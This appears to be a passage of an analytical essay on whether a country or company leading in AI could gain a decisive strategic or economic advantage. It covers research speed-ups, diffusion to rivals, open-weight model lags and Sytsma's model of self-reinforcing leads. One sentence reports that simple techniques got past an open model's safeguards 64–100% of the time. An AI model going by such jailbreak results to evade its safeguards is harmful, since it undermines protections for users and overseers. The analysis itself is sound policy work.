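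To make technology improve ten times as fast for a decade, the research workforce would have to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, ending up about 620 times larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000 and allow another factor of ten for shortages of equipment and experiments. They estimate that AI research capability would grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after it matched human research effort, far more than the 10,000-fold increase needed.

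This large margin depends on extra thinking being a substitute for waiting. Some experiments must be done in sequence, and drug trials in people take a fixed time. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which each additional researcher helps less than the last because so much of the remaining work has to happen in order. In that model, ten million times as many researchers raise technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, only a little above the 15% needed. They concede that the case is then no longer clear, especially since the model ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find.

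They also average progress across all fields. Mathematics and computer simulation could advance quickly while medicine and particle physics moved slowly. That might add up to a century of progress, but an actor that needed a new metal alloy would get little help from better mathematics.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the industrial explosion with a simple example, an automated economy that could build a copy of itself in two years if it did nothing else. If it devotes three-quarters of its output to building more factories, it grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. They think growth could become much faster, since a $100,000 robot that replaced several shifts of workers might earn back its cost in under six months.

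But the robots would start from a small base. If automated factories began with a thousandth of a country's industrial capacity, they would need about ten doublings to match the original total. That would take 25 years at the rate in the example, or ten years if their capacity doubled annually. Outside investment could shorten the early stages. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the start would be fairly gradual, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

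High-tech factories and power plants take about one to three years to build, though Tesla finished a factory in Shanghai in ten months. Permits can add time. The actor would also need miners, builders, energy suppliers and whoever controls the land to cooperate. Construction on this scale would be hard to hide, so rivals would have time to respond. Whether one country could come to dominate the world economy this way depends on how far ahead it stayed during those years.

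### The two kinds of diffusion together

The table combines diffusion into use with diffusion to rivals. "Use" means use by the actor and the people and organisations it depends on, since a state can automate its army while its shops stay the same. Depending on the contest, the rival may be another country, a competing company or, for a government that wants to escape domestic limits on its power, its own citizens.

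| | Rivals do not have comparable AI | Rivals have comparable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Little diffusion into use | The actor can find secret flaws in software and ciphers, steal information, disrupt networks, design weapons and try to persuade a few powerful people. It cannot mass-produce those weapons, govern without officials or make a country much richer. | Many actors can attack poorly defended targets, and defenders can look for the same flaws. No one can count on keeping a discovery secret, and no one gets the benefits of automated production or government. |
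| Deep diffusion into use | The actor can combine cyberattacks with automated forces, administration and, after years of construction, much greater production. It could overwhelm weaker opponents and replace people who might have refused its orders. It cannot skip slow experiments or safely assume that it could disarm a nuclear rival. | Every actor can produce and defend more than before. None can dominate the others through access to AI alone, so an advantage depends on resources and on using AI better, as in Ding's account of national power. A government may still gain power over citizens who do not control comparable systems. |

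## Does a leader's advantage leak to rivals, or does it widen?

Most of these advantages are worth much less once a rival has comparable AI, so how long a lead lasts matters as much as how large it is.

The most extreme lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". An actor with this advantage could overcome everyone else even if they joined forces, though it might choose not to.

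### Could a gradual takeoff still produce a winner?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow AI takeoff could give competitors time to catch up, which would keep something close to today's balance of power. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that one actor could get far ahead even without a sudden leap. He accepted for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

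Kokotajlo pointed out that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because navies had adopted iron-hulled steamships. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. A lead of that length might be decisive, and technology companies often have leads of several months.

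Kokotajlo also needed a reason to think the leader could keep its lead. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep its machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. An AI company, however, would have to guard one organisation for perhaps a year or two, whereas Britain had to guard a whole economy for decades. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to continue at roughly their present rate, because they depend on people, who would not change jobs or steal documents 100 times faster. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans.

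Some months later, Kokotajlo said that an important step in this argument was wrong. He had confused the number of ideas a leader keeps secret with the time its rivals need to find them. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten a month, which puts it ten months ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals will find those 100 ideas in one month, and the company would need 1,000 secrets to stay ten months ahead. It could reach that number if it made all its own discoveries, but if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, most of its progress would help its rivals just as much.

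The correction weakens the argument most in the case it was written for, a takeoff spread across many companies. It matters less if one company's progress comes mainly from its own AI researchers, because rivals don't share in that progress. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether power might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than the months they represent, and he agreed that it might. For example, if a leader knows a hundred ways into a rival's computers that the rival will discover in a month, they are still useful if the leader acts before then.

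Christiano instead objected that a company that kept its innovations to itself would still need chips, energy and other companies' private technology. He expected companies that traded to advance much faster than any that tried to hoard. He did think a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. So he and Kokotajlo disagreed more about companies than about countries.

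### The same delay at different growth rates

A fixed delay becomes more costly when growth speeds up. If two economies follow the same path but one is L years behind, and both grow at a rate of g a year, then

leader's output / follower's output = (1 + g)^L

| Follower's delay | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 18% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 1.04 | 1.4 |
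| 14 months | 1.02 | 1.2 |

If a follower stays ten years behind, the leader's economy is about 1.2 times as large as the follower's at 2% annual growth, but more than five times as large at 18%, even though the follower copies just as quickly in both cases.

If AI also speeds up copying, the gap need not widen. At 18% growth, the ratio stays at 1.2 if the delay falls from ten years to about 14 months. Such a drop is conceivable, since adoption lags have already shortened a great deal over two centuries. The outcome depends on whether AI shortens the delay by as large a factor as it raises growth.

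### What happens to countries that nobody is trying to exclude?

The 18% and the ten years both come from a 2026 model of how AI could affect poor countries, whose author makes grants to help such countries grow. The model treats an economy as a collection of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is now the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As AI makes machines cheaper, f rises along an S-curve. Growth speeds up because a country can build machines much more easily than it can add workers.

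In the central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate and end up growing by 18% a year. Poor countries get the same boost ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

In this model, nobody keeps anything secret, and poor countries can buy the same machines as rich ones but have less reason to. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker might earn $2,000, the same robot would cost the employer an extra $48,000 a year. Poor countries also pay higher interest and have less reliable electricity, and more of their output comes from farming and mining, which the author expects AI to automate later than office work.

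The delay is the time it takes for the cost of machines to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to cancel out a poor country's disadvantage. If machines are a tenth as worthwhile there, it takes 3.3 halvings, or ten years if costs halve every three years. But if AI progress were so fast that costs halved every year, the delay would be 3.3 years, and at 18% growth the ratio would be 1.7 instead of 5.2. The model's formula therefore gives a reason to doubt that the delay would still be ten years if progress were very rapid.

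Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, noted that many poor countries never completed earlier technological revolutions, so treating them as ten years late may be too optimistic. On the other hand, AI could do the work of chemical engineers that a Nigerian factory can't find, and richer economies might pay more for poor countries' minerals. The author thinks neither would close most of the gap.

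The prediction also depends on robots that can do most physical work. The author concedes that without them, poor countries could specialise in physical work and the main conclusion would matter much less. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add no more than about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. If growth rose to 3.5%, a ten-year delay would produce a ratio of only 1.4.

The model is more useful for understanding inequality than for predicting who could dominate the world. China is among its leading economies, and the countries projected to fall behind were not close to challenging the United States. But the model shows that a leader can pull away from others while selling them everything it makes.

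### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

Davidson's argument starts from the idea that with AGI and capable robots, a country could use its output to make more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

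Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another, and each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. If the larger economy initially grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%, the larger will be three times the size of the smaller after five years, six times after eight, and eleven times after nine. Its output would become infinite after ten years, which can't happen, so growth would have to slow down before then.

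The delay is fixed here too, because the smaller country reaches the larger one's starting size after exactly ten years and would follow the same path from there. But the gap in size between them widens as growth accelerates.

Davidson then considers four objections, starting with trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so if the United States has 25% of world output and the other 75% forms a trading bloc, the bloc outgrows the United States. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

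He thinks a leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States now produces 25% of world output, and if its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would reach about 70%. An alliance would start closer to that share, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

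The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips depend on companies in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, which makes machines that no one else can make. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the largest economy, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also reduce its trade gradually or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. This answer is reasonable in theory, but the leader's government would have to stay in power during those 19 months.

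The third objection, which Davidson finds the strongest, is diffusion to rivals. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. DeepSeek trained its R1 model using techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson says that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power for thinking, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can train their models on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

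Unlike the first two objections, this one can't be overcome with wealth alone. A country with a large enough economy can survive without trade, but to stop others from copying its technology, it would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson expects those sales to be enormous. AI would supply plenty of thinking, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI might therefore teach workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany too. If several American AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the profit.

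A government could ban such sales, but it would be making its own citizens poorer to make other countries even poorer, and Chinese companies might take the customers. Davidson thinks a ban is most likely after a small group has seized power, or as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries that extends the existing export controls on chips.

The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, so anyone invited to join the first bloc should worry about being left out of the second. Davidson doesn't consider this decisive, because a shared ideology might hold an alliance together and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

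He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He isn't sure any country would make that effort.

A company would find it easier to coordinate, since it could refuse any sale that helped its rivals. But it would start with almost none of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. In his example, a company acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before others match its AI. It would have to double its equipment every month to reach $512 trillion in time. He expected each doubling after AGI to take about a year, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later added that the company might have far better AI by that stage, which made the faster rate more plausible.

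### Would copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion in an online exchange after the essay came out. He argued that if China's economy advanced at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need months or years to take apart a Chinese product and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would do the secret research, leaving few people to bribe.

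Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as invention does. An engineer who copies a product has a working example to study, so AI that can design the product from scratch should be able to copy it at least as fast. Davidson was assuming that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had superintelligence.

Suppose engineers without advanced AI need a year to copy a machine, and AI lets the leader advance 100 times faster than normal. During that year, the leader makes a century of ordinary progress. If the follower's AI makes copying ten times faster, copying takes about five weeks, and the leader makes ten years of ordinary progress in that time. If it makes copying 100 times faster, copying takes under four days, and the follower is one year of ordinary progress behind, as it would have been if neither side had AI.

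Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous during an intelligence explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. He estimated that the leader might have the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that German firms using six-month-old AI could plausibly be too slow to catch up.

But he expected the burst of software progress to end, after which others would soon have equally good AI. If building robots and factories took many more years, they could still catch up. Kokotajlo thought the growth in software and in industry would overlap, so the leader could have most of the world's useful industrial capacity before its rivals' AI was good enough. They disagree about how fast machines can build machines, and better evidence about software wouldn't settle that.

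Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any leader that needed its machines, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this, for instance by hacking the company, buying it, or hiring away its staff and suppliers. Even if he is right, each of these takes time or needs someone's consent, and the leader in this scenario is only a few months ahead.

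### How far behind are rivals now?

Open-weight models are the best-measured form of diffusion to rivals, because anyone with enough hardware can use them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up each open model's score on an index of AI progress and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

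The gap widens and narrows as companies release models. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew simply because a month passed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first months of 2026. The two averages don't show a clear trend.

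The choice of tests makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the private figure is closer to the truth. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months.

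A short lead could matter most in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that earlier open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

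GLM-5.3 also offers some evidence on whether a company can delay its rivals by restricting access to a model. Anthropic gave its hacking-capable model Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

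Restricting access gave defenders a useful head start but didn't create a lasting monopoly. However, Anthropic had announced what its model could do, and competitors were selling strong models too. A leader that said nothing and had no close competitor might keep its lead longer, though we can't estimate how much longer from these figures.

A leading company's nearest rival is usually another company with closed models. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led one widely used index with 58 points. Kimi had 55, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were tied at 53. No company's released models were far ahead of all the others, which is far from the monopoly that Davidson's company would need.

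### Having the model without the chips

A rival that downloads a model also needs hardware to run it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 38 Nvidia H100 chips. A company or a government could afford that many chips, but they would only be enough to run the model on a small scale.

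Moonshot itself ran short of chips in July. Three days after introducing the earlier Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. Krywko (2026) suggests in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could help the company compete, since other organisations could then run the model on their own computers.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth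 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because of export controls.

These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that China rents computing power equivalent to about a million H100s from data centres abroad this year, and that this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be too high, because *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the American government and AI companies moved in November to block rented chips, smuggled chips and the training of Chinese models on American models' answers.

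China has plenty of electricity, and its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the US, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). Cheap power makes it easier to run large numbers of less efficient chips, but Huawei still has to manufacture those chips.

A shortage of chips weakens a rival more for some purposes than for others. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000, so a rival with a good enough model could afford many such attacks. Automated research needs far more computing power. If a leader could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI, a rival that copied its model but had a twenty-fifth of its computing power could run 800,000. The leader could still do much more research and pull ahead again.

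### The models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates compare models that people outside the company can use or at least test. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a system internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matched it three months after the release, the company's actual lead would have been seven months.

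If a company stopped releasing its best models, open models would appear to catch up with it, even though the real gap could be growing. Rivals would also lose answers to train on and products to study, which have helped them stay close until now.

When AI progress speeds up, a lead that stays constant in months can grow in ability. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a three-month lead now contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. If AI progress became 100 times faster, a three-month lead would contain 25 years of progress at the old pace. That is close to the 30 years that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive, but he based his figure on fleets and air forces that countries had already built. A leader with a 25-year advantage in software would still have to build the ships.

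## Under what conditions does an early lead become permanent?

Davidson and Kokotajlo mostly argued about copying, trade and factory building one at a time. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, combined diffusion and self-improvement in a single model in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that the follower can do nothing to close in time. The lead can be any size, but a country whose lead is shrinking doesn't have this advantage, even if it is far ahead.

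### Three gaps that affect one another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI systems are. The deployment gap is the difference in the share of work that AI does in each economy. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI. Diffusion to rivals narrows the technology gap, and diffusion into use changes the deployment gap.

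Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Zero means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. If x, z and h are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y is the gap in income, they change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

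The term with τ applies only when hardware is scarce, meaning that the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. The leader also gets a head start, a push to all three gaps that lasts 3 to 24 months.

| Parameter | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (negative) or widens by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
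| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the experience of using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The most important of these is λx. Copying, publication and theft lower it, and AI that improves AI raises it, so a positive λx means that self-improvement outpaces diffusion to rivals. A negative λx could mean that there is no self-improvement, or that there is some but rivals copy the results quickly enough to catch up.

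### Three ways for a lead to grow

A lead grows most directly when λx is positive. Suppose the leader's AI starts 28% better than the follower's, so that x is 0.25, and that nothing else affects the gap. If λx is −0.14, x halves every five years, and the leader's AI is only 6% better after ten years. If λx is +0.14, x doubles every five years, and the leader's AI is 2.7 times as good as the follower's after ten years and 55 times as good after twenty.

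Even if technology diffuses to rivals, the lead can grow through what Sytsma calls a development flywheel. People who use AI widely produce data and experience that improve it, and the better AI finds more uses. When hardware is plentiful, the deployment gap stops changing once ρ·x equals −λz·z, so z settles at ρ·x/(−λz). Substituting this into the first equation gives

change in x = (λx − βρ/λz)·x

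Both λx and λz are negative here, so the expression in brackets is positive, and the gap grows, when

βρ > λx·λz

The left side of the condition is the strength of the flywheel, and the right side is the strength of the forces that help the follower catch up. This derivation assumes that deployment adjusts quickly, but Sytsma gets the same condition when both gaps change together.

A third possibility is what Sytsma calls a hardware moat. When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much extra AI as its extra hardware can run, so h replaces z in the first equation. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is then x + h, and the same steps give

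βμ > λx·(λh + μ)

In this loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from running it and earns still more. A chip shortage can protect the leader from a follower that can't afford to build as much, even if the shortage also holds the leader back.

### Two examples

Sytsma gives parameters for several hypothetical contests. The flywheel example has strong links between technology and use, although all three gaps would close quickly without those links. In the stable-gap example, the gaps close more slowly, but the links are much weaker.

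| | Flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.20 each | −0.15 each |
| β and ρ | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| μ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Plentiful hardware: βρ against λx·λz | 0.81 against 0.04: the gap grows | 0.08 against 0.0225: the gap grows |
| Scarce hardware: βμ against λx·(λh + μ) | 0.09 against 0.02: the gap grows | 0.010 against 0.015: the gap shrinks |

The flywheel lead grows whether or not hardware is scarce. The stable-gap lead would also grow, with its parameters unchanged, if the leader had all the chips it could use. It shrinks in this example because the chip shortage limits how much the leader can learn from using its better AI.

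Even with scarce hardware, the stable gap shrinks very slowly. Solving the equations shows that x eventually halves about every 32 years, so a fourfold lead would still be a twofold lead 32 years later. Catching up this slowly would make little practical difference to a government that had fallen behind.

### What happened in 4,000 simulated contests

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each parameter at random from its range. In about 20% of the runs, the follower was catching up. Between 39% and 62% of the runs reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. Starting from equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years to open such a gap.

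A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how many runs converged. This is because the equations' conditions for divergence don't include the head start, which affects only how large the gap is when it begins to grow or shrink.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, 80 depended on the hardware moat, and two depended on the flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produced the gap by itself because the leader usually ran short of hardware as it used more AI.

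In a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. Both medians exclude runs that would have taken more than 20 years, so they are lower than a longer simulation would give.

### How much did the assumptions decide?

The summary also claims that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions", but the simulations don't support this as well as they seem to. λx was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of the runs, meaning that self-improvement outpaced diffusion to rivals from the start. Given the ranges of the other parameters, all of those runs were bound to diverge.

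About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5%) did, and more than half converged. The sign of λx therefore predicts the model's outcome fairly well, but we can't use the model to estimate how likely either sign is. That depends on evidence about r, the returns to research effort, and about how quickly rivals copy.

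The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from Forethought's work on automated AI research and assumed that automation would make the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the whole economy, and that rivals would fail to copy a quarter of the gain. These assumptions give 0.53 a year. But that figure is a constant rate at which the leader would pull away, whereas in the model λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the leader in the model pulls away faster and faster, which requires self-improvement to keep accelerating.

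The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either and lets both vary from 0 to 1. When λx and λz are both negative, their product is at most 0.108. If β and ρ are drawn uniformly from their range, their product exceeds 0.108 about 65% of the time. Most runs would therefore diverge if hardware were never scarce, however quickly the gaps tended to close.

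Sytsma's range for λz probably favours the follower, however. It is based on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption, and it implies that a deployment gap would halve in about two to eight years without other influences. That speed is plausible for buying a device but optimistic for reorganising an economy, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. A slower rate would make a self-reinforcing lead easier to achieve.

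All these values stay fixed for 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues argue that shortages of human labour, computing power or data could weaken the self-improvement loop as it runs, so λx might start positive and then fall. Copying might also become more worthwhile as the gap widened. Sytsma notes that this could turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap, and doesn't claim that a decisive economic advantage must be permanent.

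The model also leaves out trade in goods, alliances and AI accidents, and it measures income rather than military power. Leaving out trade is a serious limitation because Davidson thought it might be the main way a leader's technology spread.

### What if people are still needed?

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, so a country with more AI workers can keep producing more without running short of human ones. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage is still possible if AI replaces people imperfectly, but that a deployment gap then adds less to the income gap as long as people still do much of the work.

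Economists who emphasise bottlenecks think the work that people still do matters a great deal, because it limits the gain from AI, as in partly automated research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of tasks that can't fully substitute for one another. If all tasks were equally demanding and the economy needed them in fixed proportions, AI would have to do 99 out of 100 tasks to raise output a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti allow somewhat more flexibility.

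Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American economic data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but not until about 2060. One input is unusually uncertain because they asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".

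Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. It has one stock of ideas for the whole economy, so it can't represent AI research that speeds up AI research. It also spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. Coey admits that suggesting changes to the model is much easier than building one that includes them.

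Current AI is far from replacing people completely, even in work done entirely on computers. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best AI agent could fully complete 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects. The best score has risen rapidly from 2.5% when the test began, but the leading countries are not yet in the situation that Sytsma's model describes.

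Bottlenecks limit a leader's economic advantage more than its ability to do harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can disable the whole chain. A leader whose AI was superhuman only at software could therefore hack a rival's financial system even if it never gained a decisive economic advantage.

### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies the follower could have adopted when the leader's income was five times its own. The first, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries.

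| Policy and strength | Hundredfold gaps prevented, with self-improvement | Hundredfold gaps prevented, without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

"Prevented" means the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20. When strong denial failed against self-improvement, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

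The difference between the columns depends heavily on how strong Sytsma assumed each policy to be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which is enough to turn only 12% of the positive values in the range negative, so it is unsurprising that the policy prevented few extreme gaps. A policy that cut a leader off from most of its chips might have a much larger effect. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

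Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-improvement, strong denial prevents about 25% of extreme gaps if the follower acts early, roughly twice as many as if it waits until the gap is fivefold. But Sytsma finds that without self-improvement, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, so delay does not always matter as much.

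It's also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. The United States, the leader in computing power, imposed the export controls on AI chips against China. A follower could restrict the leader's chips only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed, such as ASML's machines.

### What should a government do when it can't tell?

Sytsma advises governments to look for evidence of the feedback loops, such as how quickly the use of AI is expanding, how much of the resulting income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from use. The size of the lead is not enough to go on, because in Sytsma's examples the paths look the same during the head start, whether the lead later disappears or grows explosively. A government that waits for a large income gap will understand its situation better but may have less ability to change it.

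The case for early action also depends on how much a follower loses by acting. Suppose it would lose 100 units by falling permanently behind and 5 by attempting early denial. If denial prevents a quarter of the permanent gaps that arise when self-improvement outpaces copying, it saves 25 units on average in that case. Leaving the other cases aside, denial is worthwhile only if the government thinks the chance of such self-improvement is above 20%. The chance would have to be higher if denial provoked a harmful response from the leader.

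*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, offers a way to plan without settling on a forecast. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman formerly built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the best systems. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds, and US priorities differ between them.

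| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Consider a national effort like the Manhattan Project, tighten export controls and work with China to avoid losing control of AI | Protect the lead, but slow development if safety falls behind |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Stay at the frontier and prepare for attacks by anyone who copies it | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
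| Limited AI, hard to copy | Keep funding research and get AI into wide use early | Use the lead to improve medicine, education and industry |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own | Make trusted systems the standard choice, as in the contest over 5G |

Keeping self-improvement and copying separate improves on Sytsma's model, which combines them in λx. A λx close to zero could mean either that the leader was making little progress or that others were copying its rapid progress as fast as it was made. These situations call for different policies, since only the second puts powerful new systems in many hands, exposing everyone to them.

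Sullivan and Feldman recommend that a government choose the most likely world as its base case and test each policy against it. They say it should also protect itself in the worlds where it is most exposed, even if those are less likely. It should know which policies work in several worlds, which it can reverse and which would do damage if its base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would track how fast AI advances, how fast it is copied and Chinese investment, so that the government could change course.

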